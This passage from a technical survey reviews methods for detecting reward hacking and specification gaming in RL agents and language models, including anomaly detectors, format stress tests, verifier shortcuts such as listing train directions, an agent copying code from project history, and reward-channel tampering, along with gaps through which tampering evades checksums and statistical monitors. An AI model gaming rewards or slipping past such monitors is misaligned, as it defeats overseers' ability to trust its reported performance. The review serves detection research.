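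Their benchmark, Polynomaly, supplies a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose performance people have checked and found acceptable. The detector must then decide whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors run the unknown policy in the simulator. At regular intervals they take the state it has reached and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action there. If P and Q are these two distributions and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

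JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An alternative is the Hellinger distance, ½ Σ (√P(i) − √Q(i))².

For example, the COVID policy chooses each day whether to tighten, keep or relax the rules. Suppose the trusted policy gives these options probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the unknown policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.31, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33, out of a maximum of 1. The unknown policy's anomaly score is either the mean of these distances over the run or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

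The table shows the AUROC of two of the detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50 percent.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed monitored only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
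| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Neither detector is reliable on every task, and the one that works better on one task can be useless on another. On the COVID task, for example, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did worse than guessing.

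The samples are also very small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so the detectors that scored 81.0 and 76.2 percent ordered 17 and 16 pairs correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward. The benchmark leaves out ambiguous policies, which probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). For each detector and task, they give the highest F1 that any threshold produces. All the detectors reach 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged all ten policies would also score 0.824, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. Flagging every policy would match 5 of the 15 F1 scores they report.

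One difficulty is summarising a whole run in one number. A mean can hide a policy that copies the trusted one nearly all the time but departs from it at a few decisive moments. The range would register those moments, but a single odd moment in a good policy would raise it too. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that a language model can be rewarded for adopting a flattering tone while its overall divergence from its starting model hardly changes. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) tested standard outlier detectors on language-model agents after averaging the steps of each trajectory into a single vector. F1 stayed below 0.70 because averaging diluted the anomalous steps.

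### Choosing what to compare

Later work has mostly changed what the detector compares. Laidlaw and colleagues reused several of these simulations and found a weakness in comparing actions. In the insulin simulation, their proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so an agent trained on it can give slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Each action looks normal, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often the two policies visit each state reveals the problem.

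Laidlaw and colleagues penalised these distances during training to restrain agents. In the insulin simulation, penalising distance between actions gave a best true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the base policy's −72.6. Penalising distance between the states and actions visited raised it to −47.6. They estimated this second distance by training a separate network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and a monitor could use the same network.

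They also proved a result that connects distance with gaming. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the agent's visited states and actions are from the base policy's. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 3. If χ² is 16, the true gain is at least (3 − 2.4)/0.8 = 0.75, so the agent has really improved. If χ² is 36, the bound is −0.75, and the true reward may have gone up or down. A monitor could therefore use this result to clear an agent but not to convict one, since a large distance only removes the guarantee. There is also no guarantee if the agent does something the base policy never does, as with many new exploits. And the designer still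 needs some measurements of the true reward to estimate r, though only for the base policy's behaviour.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for anomalies in how a reward model represents each answer internally. Answers that exploit the reward model appear as outliers compared with answers from before reinforcement learning, and a chi-squared test flags them.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The experiment tests whether activations reveal a change in how a model reaches its answer, though these models weren't gaming a reward. The detectors learned what activations looked like on easy questions with the names that signalled correct answers, and then had to detect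 use of the faulty rule on hard questions. The best detector had an average AUROC of 94 percent on Mistral 7B but only 79 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Detection had been easier in most cases in an earlier setup with one name for each behaviour, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors had been picking up the unfamiliar name.

### Surprising sequences of actions

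Two of the six detectors in the study by Shihab and colleagues look for unusual behaviour without needing a true score. The objective-misalignment detector models the order of the agent's actions. It counts every run of three consecutive actions in episodes of normal behaviour and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each action given the two before it. For a new episode of N actions, it then computes the perplexity,

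PPL = 2^[−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁)].

A perplexity of 3 means the actions were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely options. The detector flags an episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean for normal episodes.

Shihab and colleagues tried this on a known case, a Tetris agent that paused the game forever to avoid losing. The detector flagged it with a confidence of 0.91. Pausing is surprising only under a model of normal play. If the model were fitted to the agent's own actions, a pause would follow two pauses with probability 1, and the perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value.

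Even then, the result depends on how the programmer handles sequences that never occurred in the normal episodes. Suppose the game has five actions (left, right, rotate, drop and pause) and nobody paused in normal play. The estimated probability of a third pause after two is then 0/0. A common remedy, called add-one smoothing, adds 1 to every count, which makes the probability 1/5 and the perplexity of endless pausing 5. If normal episodes have a mean perplexity of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 4 and the detector flags the agent. If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation 0.6, the threshold is 5.2 and the detector does not flag it. A different smoothing method might give an unseen action a probability of one in a thousand, which would raise the perplexity to 1,000, and the detector would flag the agent in both cases.

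But people sometimes pause Tetris. If the normal episodes include a few long breaks, in which two pauses in a row are followed by another 95 percent of the time, pausing forever has a perplexity of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The paused agent would then score as more normal than someone playing the game. Shihab and colleagues don't describe their smoothing method or say whether their normal episodes contained pauses, so their result is hard to generalise from.

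The detector also has no lower threshold, so it can't flag behaviour for being too predictable. A boat that circles by holding a turn could well have low perplexity, because boats that race as intended also hold a turn on every bend. The model takes only actions as input, so it can't detect that the boat is in a lagoon.

Averaging over an episode can hide a brief exploit. If 980 of an episode's 1,000 actions have a probability of 1/3 and the other 20 have a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is about 3.2, compared with 3 without the 20 unlikely actions. Even if those 20 actions triggered a bug worth thousands of points, the detector would probably miss it.

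The method needs adapting for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous forces that almost never repeat exactly. The 2025 version of the study mentions measuring how smooth the movement is in such tasks, but doesn't explain how these measures fit into the perplexity calculation. Changing the perplexity threshold from 2 standard deviations to 1.5 or 2.5 shifted F1 by up to 0.06, more than changing any other setting did. (The 2026 text calls the correlation threshold the most sensitive setting, but its table lists a shift of 0.05 for it.) If the perplexities of normal episodes follow a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations falsely flags about 2.3 percent of them.

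### Scores outside the usual range

The exploitation-pattern detector flags scores that are too extreme to be plausible. It computes the lower and upper quartiles of normal scores, Q₁ and Q₃, and flags any score below Q₁ − 3(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 3(Q₃ − Q₁). Quartiles are a sensible choice because a few extreme scores barely change them but can greatly inflate a standard deviation.

The bounds are very wide. Suppose human scores in a boat race are spread evenly from 80 to 120, with an average of 100. The quartiles are 90 and 110, so the detector accepts anything from 30 to 170. The CoastRunners boat, which scored 20 percent above the human average, would score 120 here and pass. Rules of this kind can catch a bug that awards a million points, but not an exploit that scores slightly higher than honest play.

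Shihab and colleagues also mention bounds of three median absolute deviations on either side of the median, but don't say how these relate to the quartile rule. For normally distributed scores, the quartile rule flags those more than 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, about two in a million, while the median-based bounds would flag those more than 2.0 standard deviations away, about 4 percent.

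A suitable range in one game is a poor guide to the suitable range in another. When Shihab and colleagues trained their detectors on one type of environment and tested them on another, this detector's performance fell the most, by 22 percent. The performance of the specification-gaming and proxy-optimisation detectors fell by 8 to 12 percent.

In another test, the detector identified four of the five known kinds of exploit in OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulation, where agents had learned to abuse the physics. According to the study, it flagged impossible positions and speeds. The published rule uses only scores, so this test must have used further bounds that the study doesn't specify.

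For comparison, Shihab and colleagues ran several general-purpose methods on the same episodes:

- An LSTM autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a sequence of states, actions and rewards and tries to reconstruct it, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar sequence.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around normal episodes, here described by ten statistics of their rewards, and flags whatever falls outside.
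- An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags the episodes that take few splits to separate from the rest.
- Behavioural cloning trains a network to imitate expert demonstrations, and the monitor flags an agent whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from this clone is above 2.0.
- A random forest, unlike the others, learns from episodes that experts have already labelled as gaming or honest.

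Behavioural cloning is the closest method to Polynomaly, with the clone as the trusted policy. It shares Polynomaly's limitation, because an agent that finds a better strategy than the experts' also moves away from the clone.

### Novelty is not gaming

An anomaly detector measures only how unusual a strategy is, so it can't tell an exploit from a legitimate surprise like AlphaGo's Move 37.

In the study by Shihab and colleagues, an agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, tried running backwards early in training, and the unusual movements set off the objective-misalignment detector. This exploration eventually led to a 12 percent gain in energy efficiency. Energy efficiency was part of the study's measure of success in such tasks, so the researchers counted the alarm as false. They don't explain how running backwards produced the gain. The timing of the alarm matters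 for detection, because nobody could have known that early whether the exploration would help.

Of the 50 false alarms that Shihab and colleagues examined, 42 percent were new but legitimate strategies, mostly from early in training, when agents vary their behaviour most. The researchers suggest using different thresholds early and late in training. A more lenient early threshold would have avoided flagging the cheetah, but it would also give an agent more time to learn an exploit it had found early. The detectors also missed some unfamiliar exploits, which fitted none of the six categories and accounted for 26 percent of 50 missed gaming episodes.

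One response is to let the detector choose what people look at and leave the verdict to them. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that does this for language-model agents. A language model summarises each action in general terms, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights the regions where one group of agents is more active than the others. For group g at point p, the highlighted quantity is

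Δ(p) = f_g(p) − the average of f(p) over the other groups,

where f is the density of a group's actions at that point.

The researchers used it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, searched the project's history unusually often. It was copying the original code, which was still in the history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. A fixed rule or an AI judge could easily have missed this, since programmers regularly consult a project's history. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar exploit from another benchmark, it described the search as routine until they told it about the problem.

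The tool can save reviewers a lot of reading. On a set of impossible coding tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating, reviewers who followed its suggested order would reach the first clear case of cheating at about the 4th action, compared with the 91st in random order. On Commit0, they would reach it at the 1st action instead of the 6th. Zhong and colleagues stress that many of the differences the tool highlights are harmless, such as one model's preference for a particular way of debugging.

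### When gaming is part of normal behaviour

Anomaly detection fails when its examples of normal behaviour already contain gaming. If an agent finds an exploit in the first episodes of training, and the monitor uses those episodes as its reference, the monitor treats the exploit as normal. It may then flag the agent for starting to do the task as intended.

With score bounds, this can happen suddenly. In the boat race example, suppose honest scores are spread evenly from 80 to 120 and an exploit scores 500. If 20 percent of the reference episodes use the exploit, the upper bound rises from 170 to about 190, and the detector still flags a score of 500. If 30 percent use it, the upper quartile is itself 500, the bound rises to about 1,700, and the detector no longer flags the exploit. A share this large is plausible, since the experts in the study labelled 26.4 percent of the episodes from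 one learning algorithm, A3C, as gaming, though not all of those need have had extreme scores.

Training only on episodes that experts have judged honest avoids the problem but requires labels, and it is unclear whether the study did this for the autoencoder. The study describes the training data as "the 2,156 expert-annotated non-hacking episodes", but 2,156 is the size of the whole labelled set, and the experts found gaming in 21.3 percent of it, or about 460 episodes. Either the number is wrong or the autoencoder was trained on some gaming episodes as if they were normal.

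Detectors that compare agents with each other have a similar weakness, because comparison helps less when more of the group is gaming. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, took up the anomaly-detection approach of Pan and colleagues and used language models to look for gaming in 517 synthetic coding sessions. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 of 0.45 when given one session at a time and 0.63 when given sessions in groups. All the models identified the type of exploit more accurately as the honest share of a group rose from 25 to 90 percent.

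Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their tool, whose signal weakens when every group misbehaves equally. The results on Commit0 were fairly close to this case. Closing a loophole there lowered the scores of five models, four of them by about 12 percentage points. The researchers found the loophole because MiniMax-M2.5 relied on it much more heavily than the other models did.

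## Does a high score survive changes that should not matter?

Comparing agents doesn't reveal an exploit they all use, but a tester can still expose it by changing the conditions. If a robot moves forward only because of a bug in the simulator, a slight change to the physics should remove most of its reward, while a robot that has learned to walk should lose much less. Similarly, if a judge model gives a summary a high score because of its bullet points, the score should fall when the same sentences appear as a paragraph. The 2026 version of the study by Shihab and colleagues turns this idea into a procedure, the Evaluator Stress Test.

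### Format effect and content effect

The test makes two kinds of change. Format changes alter features that a model could exploit but keep the substance. For a text, they turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or alter the markup. Content changes paraphrase the text or extract its key information but keep the layout. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a format change alters the physics parameters, boundary conditions or observation noise, and the equivalent of a content change alters features relevant to the goal.

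For each text, the test generates five versions of each kind, and the judge scores all ten, which takes about 0.8 seconds. The format effect is the original's score minus the average score of the reformatted versions. The content effect is the original's score minus the average score of the versions with changed content. The test then computes

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect + ε),

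where ε is a small constant. It flags the output if G is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6 to maximise F1 on human-labelled examples.

In one case, the judge gave a clear, concise summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. The format effect was 0.08 and the content effect was 0.15, so G is about 0.35 and the summary passes.

Their contrasting case is a repetitive summary full of bullet points and headings, which the judge rated 8.2 and people rated 5.1. Its format effect was 0.31. Its content effect was −0.12, which means the judge gave higher scores to the versions with changed content. Shihab and colleagues don't give G for this case, but their formula yields 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. They state that G ranges from 0 to 1, but that is true only if neither effect is negative.

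The test still flags this summary, but if the content effect fell to −0.35, the denominator would be −0.04 and G about −7.8. The summary would then pass, even though the judge's response to its formatting would be the same.

The signs are also a problem in the main summarisation experiment. Adding bullet points and headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, and paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. The researchers interpret this as format exploitation, but by their own definition the format effect is −0.23. The increase shows that the judge has a bias towards bullet points and headings. But a model exploiting that bias would already be using them, and its score would fall when the tester removed them.

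G also does not depend on the absolute size of the effects. If the effects are 0.02 and 0.01, G is 0.67 and the test flags the output, although neither change affected the judge's score much. Requiring a minimum format effect would prevent such flags.

### Did the change preserve the meaning?

The test is informative only if reformatting preserves the substance, so automatic audits check each change. One language model converts both texts into vectors, whose cosine similarity must be above 0.85. Another estimates the probability that each text implies the other, and both probabilities must be above 0.7. Summaries must also keep most of the original's key entities, and reformatted texts must stay within 5 percent of the original length. About 94 percent of format changes and 92 percent of content changes pass. When people checked 100 samples of each type, they judged about 87 percent to be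 equivalent to the originals.

The audits seem to matter a great deal, since the false positive rate was 6.2 percent for format changes that passed them and 18.3 percent for those that failed. Shihab and colleagues also report that stricter audits halve the false positive rate to 3.1 percent but lower recall from 78.6 to 71.3 percent. However, they give the same figures for a different analysis, which sorts the changes by how confidently they passed, so it is unclear which analysis produced them.

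The study defines the content effect as the response to a change in content quality, but its audits also require content changes to preserve meaning. A good judge should give a faithful paraphrase the same score as the original, so both effects would be close to zero and G would depend mostly on noise.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for judge models, treats paraphrasing as a change that should not affect the score. To test whether a judge responds to substance, it rewrites an answer to clearly violate the grading criteria while keeping the same topic and structure. A reliable judge should then change its verdict. These edits would fit the stress test's definition of a content effect better than paraphrases do.

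Rewriting can also have side effects that don't alter the meaning, so the audits won't catch them. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, when asked to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, nearly always corrected typing errors as well. Suppose that removing bullet points lowers a score by 0.10 but the corrections raise it by 0.06. The measured format effect is then only 0.04. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the new version to put the bullet points back, and then compare the two rewritten versions. Both have the corrections, so the difference is 0.10. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their influence on the score doesn't depend on the attribute under test.

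Responses can also be edited by fixed rules. The rules in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) change only spelling and punctuation. The researchers still assumed that the original labels applied and did not check each altered response.

### The theorem and its missing premise

Shihab and colleagues also offer a theorem, according to which a high G guarantees a gap between the judge's score J and the true quality H. Let y be the original output and T(y) its reformatted version. The theorem has two stated premises:

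- Reformatting changes the true quality by at most δ, with probability at least 1 − α.
- The audit classifies changes as valid or invalid with an accuracy of at least 1 − β.

If G is above the threshold τ, the conclusion is that

E[J(y) − H(y)] ≥ τ/(1 − τ) · C − δ − βM,

where C is the content effect and M is the largest change in score that any alteration produces. With a threshold of 0.6, the factor τ/(1 − τ) is 1.5. The main text puts δ at 0.15 or less and leaves out the last term.

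The proof first rearranges G > τ to show that the format effect is greater than τ/(1 − τ) · (C + ε). This step is valid if the denominator of G is positive. The proof then uses the first premise to replace H(y) with H(T(y)), and splits the gap into two parts:

J(y) − H(y) ≥ [J(y) − J(T(y))] + [J(T(y)) − H(T(y))] − δ.

The first bracket is the format effect. The second is the judge's error on the reformatted version, which doesn't appear in the final bound. Dropping this error is valid only if it isn't negative, so the proof needs a third premise, that the judge does not underrate the reformatted version. The paper doesn't state this premise, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

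A counterexample that is not in the paper shows why the premise matters. Suppose the original and the reformatted version both have a true quality of 0.8, but the judge scores them 0.8 and 0.5. If the content effect is 0.1, G is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the test flags the output. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.15 before the audit allowance δ, which can be zero here because reformatting did not change the quality. But the judge scored the original correctly, so the real gap is zero.

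An allowance of 0.15 would cover this case but not a more extreme one. If the judge gives the reformatted version 0.2 and the content effect is 0.3, G is 0.67 and the guaranteed gap is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, even though the real gap is still zero.

Judges make this kind of mistake. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reward models on pairs of answers to mathematics problems. In the original benchmark, the better answer always gave its result in a box and the worse one always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy at picking the better answer from above 95 percent to 73 percent. A model that solves a problem honestly and puts the result in a box could therefore have a large format effect just because the judge is brittle.

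Wu and colleagues also point out that it is hard to alter an answer and keep it exactly equivalent. Adding quotation marks around an answer doesn't change its meaning, but a judge could reasonably mark the answer down for style. They therefore mostly transform both answers in a pair and check whether the judge still prefers the same one.

If we add the third premise and ignore audit errors, the proof supports a simpler guarantee that doesn't need the content effect or the ratio G. The gap is at least the format effect minus δ. For the repetitive summary, that is 0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16 on the scale of the effects. The published bound guarantees nothing for this summary, because the summary's negative content effect makes the bound negative.

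### A change that cannot alter the task

Some tasks allow changes that preserve the substance exactly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The verifier, the program that checks the answers, tests only whether a rule classifies the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing each train's direction ("train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound").

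To detect this, the researchers rename every train and car, keep attributes such as colour, and check the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. Renaming can't change the logic of the task, and the verifier treats all names alike, so this test avoids the problems of altered meaning and a brittle judge.

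The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, whose training included reinforcement learning against verifiers, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without such training, produced none. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were on tasks in the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts were disguised, such as GPT-5's formally valid rule that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars listed by name.

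These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the researchers also trained two copies of one base model with different verifiers. With the original verifier, a gap between the two checks appeared partway through training and kept growing, while the gap stayed near zero with a verifier that used renamed tasks. The main limitation is that few tasks have such an exact symmetry. Renaming the parts of a news summary, for example, might change its quality.

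### Results on language models

Shihab and colleagues tested their method on 1,200 labelled instances from four tasks: summarisation, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations. An ensemble of three detectors, which combines the stress test with correlation tracking and a check for correct answers with invalid reasoning, reached 74.2 percent precision and 78.6 percent recall. In the abstract, they attribute these figures to the stress test.

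They are also identical to the results for one part of the experiment, in which GPT-4 judged summaries. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7 and 75.2 percent for the full set, at the same threshold of 0.6. Another passage gives the threshold for this lower pair as 0.5. That can't be right if the higher pair belongs to 0.6, because raising a threshold flags fewer outputs and so can't increase recall.

The stress test raised the ensemble's F1 modestly, from 0.694 to 0.734. Removing only the format changes lowered F1 to 0.696, while removing only the content changes lowered it to 0.717, so most of the benefit came from the format changes. The method did not depend heavily on the particular edits used to tune it, since F1 was 0.709 with three new kinds of edit, including reordered sentences and a shift between formal and casual language.

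A bigger limitation is that reformatting can't expose exploits that don't depend on format. In tests on 150 instances each of confident falsehoods, flattery and fabricated citations, the stress test caught only 11 to 18 percent, while correlation tracking caught 67 to 71 percent and the ensemble caught 70 to 75 percent. On exploits that did depend on format, the stress test caught 76 percent and correlation tracking caught 48 percent.

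The two methods complement each other, as the researchers argue. However, the correlation tracker missed about three in ten exploits unaffected by format, contrary to the researchers' claim that such exploits necessarily create a divergence it detects. For these exploits, the ensemble improved on the tracker alone by only about 3 percentage points, so detection still depended mainly on human ratings.

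### Can the test work on game-playing agents?

Reformatting a text before a judge rescores it leaves the content unchanged, but an agent in a modified simulator has to act again. The agent may then fail because it adapts badly, whether or not it was exploiting anything before.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) shows how common such failures are by testing agents on modified Atari games, most of them made easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. They play worse when the opponent stands still after returning the ball, even though this should make the game easier. People improved on 13 of 15 modified games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents tested, lost more than half its performance on 10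 of them.

Blüml and colleagues call these agents misaligned because they choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. But an agent that wins at Pong by watching its opponent has still done what the designer wanted, so it isn't gaming the reward. A monitor that flagged every large drop in score would therefore flag many agents that aren't gaming the reward.

The ratio G could help with this. If an agent loses 0.5 of its score whether the tester changes the physics or the goal, G is 0.5 and the agent passes. But if it loses 0.5 when the physics changes and 0.3 when the goal changes, G is about 0.63, and the test flags the agent even if it is only bad at adapting.

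The study provides no evidence of how often this would happen. In the 2026 abstract, Shihab and colleagues credit the stress test with 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall in reinforcement learning. They had credited the same figures to the six detectors in July 2025, in a version that did not mention a stress test. The precision and recall for each of the six categories are also the same in both versions, to three decimal places.

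None of the six detectors, as the 2026 appendix describes them, changes the physics or perturbs anything else. The paper also gives no value of G for any reinforcement-learning episode, so its reinforcement-learning figures are evidence about the six detectors and not about the stress test.

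## How can interference with the reward signal be detected?

The tests described so far assume that the agent received the reward that the reward program was meant to give. That assumption fails if the agent has changed the program or the channel that delivers its output. A monitor can look for such interference by searching the rewards for odd patterns or by checking that the program and channel are intact. Shihab and colleagues do both, though the names of their detectors are confusing. Their reward-tampering detector looks only at statistics of the rewards, while their wireheading detector checks the code and the signal.

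### Odd patterns in the rewards

The reward-tampering detector reduces each episode to ten numbers. The study names eight of them. Four are the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate) of the rewards. The other four are the autocorrelation (how closely each reward resembles earlier ones), the trend (whether rewards rise or fall over the episode), the largest jump between rewards, and the number of jumps above three standard deviations.

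An Isolation Forest then scores how unusual each episode is. It builds many trees, each from a random sample of the data (*RIFT*, 2026). To build a tree, it picks a feature at random and cuts the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values. It keeps cutting the resulting groups in the same way until every episode is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. An episode's path length is the number of cuts it takes to reach its final group.

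Outliers have short paths because normal points are more concentrated and take more cuts to separate, according to *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022). In an illustration from *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018), three cuts isolate an outlier. Suppose 99 episodes have a mean reward between 90 and 110, and one has a mean of 500. A random cut on this feature can fall anywhere between 90 and 500, so it has about a 95 percent chance (390/410) of falling above 110, which isolates the outlier and leaves the other 99 episodes together.

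The anomaly score of an episode x is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)),

where E[h(x)] is its average path length over all the trees and c(n) is the average path length expected in a sample of n episodes. With samples of 256, c(n) is about 10.2. An episode that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 cuts scores 0.76.

An agent that gives itself one enormous reward is easy to isolate because that reward raises the mean, the variance, the kurtosis and the largest jump together. A large legitimate reward has the same effect. Suppose a game gives no reward on most steps but has a 1 percent chance on each step of yielding a treasure chest worth 100 points. In an episode of 100 steps with one chest, the jump in reward is about ten standard deviations. About one episode in 54 will contain four or more chests by chance, and its mean reward will be at least four times the average. The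 forest measures only how rare these values are, so it can flag such an episode even though nobody has tampered with the reward. Of the 50 false alarms that Shihab and colleagues examined, 28 percent occurred because random variation in rewards set off this detector.

The study's threshold also seems hard to reconcile with its results. It is set at the 90th percentile of scores in the training data, so the detector flags a tenth of those episodes whether or not any agent has tampered. If the 2,156 labelled episodes resembled the training data, the detector would flag about 216 of them. The experts found gaming in about 460 episodes, and the three most common categories account for 89.7 percent of those, which leaves about 47 for reward tampering, exploitation patterns and wireheading combined. Even if all 47 were reward tampering and the detector caught every one, its precision would be about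 22 percent. To reach the reported 72.1 percent, the detector would have to flag far fewer episodes than its threshold implies.

### Checking the machinery

A cryptographic checksum, or hash, is a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string. A monitor can store the hash of the reward program when training starts, recalculate it before each episode and raise an alarm if it has changed.

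The monitor can also trace system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or send data. A trace can show that the agent's process tried to open the reward program for writing, even if the attempt failed. The wireheading detector in Shihab and colleagues' study combines checksums with system-call tracing. It flags unauthorised access to the functions that compute the reward, and changes to the reward signal that do not match the expected computation. The study doesn't specify which files and calls the detector covers.

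Both methods can miss tampering. A hash shows only that a file was intact when it was checked, so an agent could change the file and restore it between two checks. A running program also has a copy of its code in memory, and hashing the file would not detect a change to that copy. If the agent's code runs in the same process as the reward program, it may be able to change the copy without a system call.

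A stronger check is to recompute the reward somewhere the agent cannot write to. Suppose a robot can earn up to 2 points on each of eight steps. It has altered the channel that delivers its rewards, which now repeats the rewards from an honest episode earlier in training.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
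| Correct reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Delivered reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

All ten features have the same values as in the honest episode, so the Isolation Forest has to give both episodes the same score. A checksum of the reward program doesn't detect the interference either, because the robot changed the channel, not the program. But if the monitor has its own record of the observations, it can run a clean copy of the program on them. This gives a total of 2 instead of 8 and shows that the rewards at steps 4, 7 and 8 are wrong.

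A tampered reward can fall within the normal range even if the agent does nothing to hide the tampering. Coding agents often receive 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a tampered 1 is identical to a legitimate one.

A different software version or randomness in the scoring could also make the two rewards differ, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) therefore combines several kinds of evidence. In this benchmark, agents edit machine-learning code, and the system compares the reported result with one from a trusted scoring script. It treats a changed hash of the evaluation code as direct evidence of tampering, and certain logged file accesses as direct evidence that the agent tried to reach the test data. If the two results differ but there is no such evidence, it labels the episode inconclusive.

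### From the task to the score

An agent can also earn an undeserved reward without touching the reward program, for example by reading hidden answers or adding an extra file to the material that the program grades. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) built a system that covers the whole process from task to score. It is the strongest recent system of this kind, though they designed it to evaluate language-model agents, not to train them.

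BenchShield divides a run into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of its output, grading, collection of the reward, and the release of logs or feedback. It records events that could affect the score, such as a hidden file becoming visible to the agent or the collector reading a score from a particular source. It then checks these events against six structural conditions and leaves a seventh, semantic condition for review.

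| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Observation | Hidden tests and answers stay hidden from the agent |
| 2. Authority | The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader |
| 3. Handoff | Only the declared outputs pass from the agent to the grader |
| 4. Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader's output |
| 5. Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed output never counts as success |
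| 6. Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers from one run do not leak protected information or contaminate another run |
| 7. Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the task intends |

The researchers wrote the six structural conditions in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, and used a model checker to explore the states their model could reach. They checked that safe configurations never break a condition, that an honest agent can still finish the task, and that unsafe configurations produce an example of a violation. These checks test the logic of the model, but they don't establish that the containers and permissions of a real benchmark behave as they do in the model.

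BenchShield analyses the task files for weaknesses before any agent runs. It traces whether protected information, failures, stale data or the agent's influence could affect the score. Five attempts combined found 77 to 100 percent of the complete chains of weaknesses that agents had exploited in three benchmarks. A single attempt found 66 to 95 percent on average.

A task can have a weakness that a particular agent doesn't exploit. In one task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer, and the hidden answers were available online. One agent worked from the records as intended, while another downloaded the answers. Both received full reward. A monitor based only on the task's weakness would wrongly flag the first agent, and one based only on rewards would miss the second.

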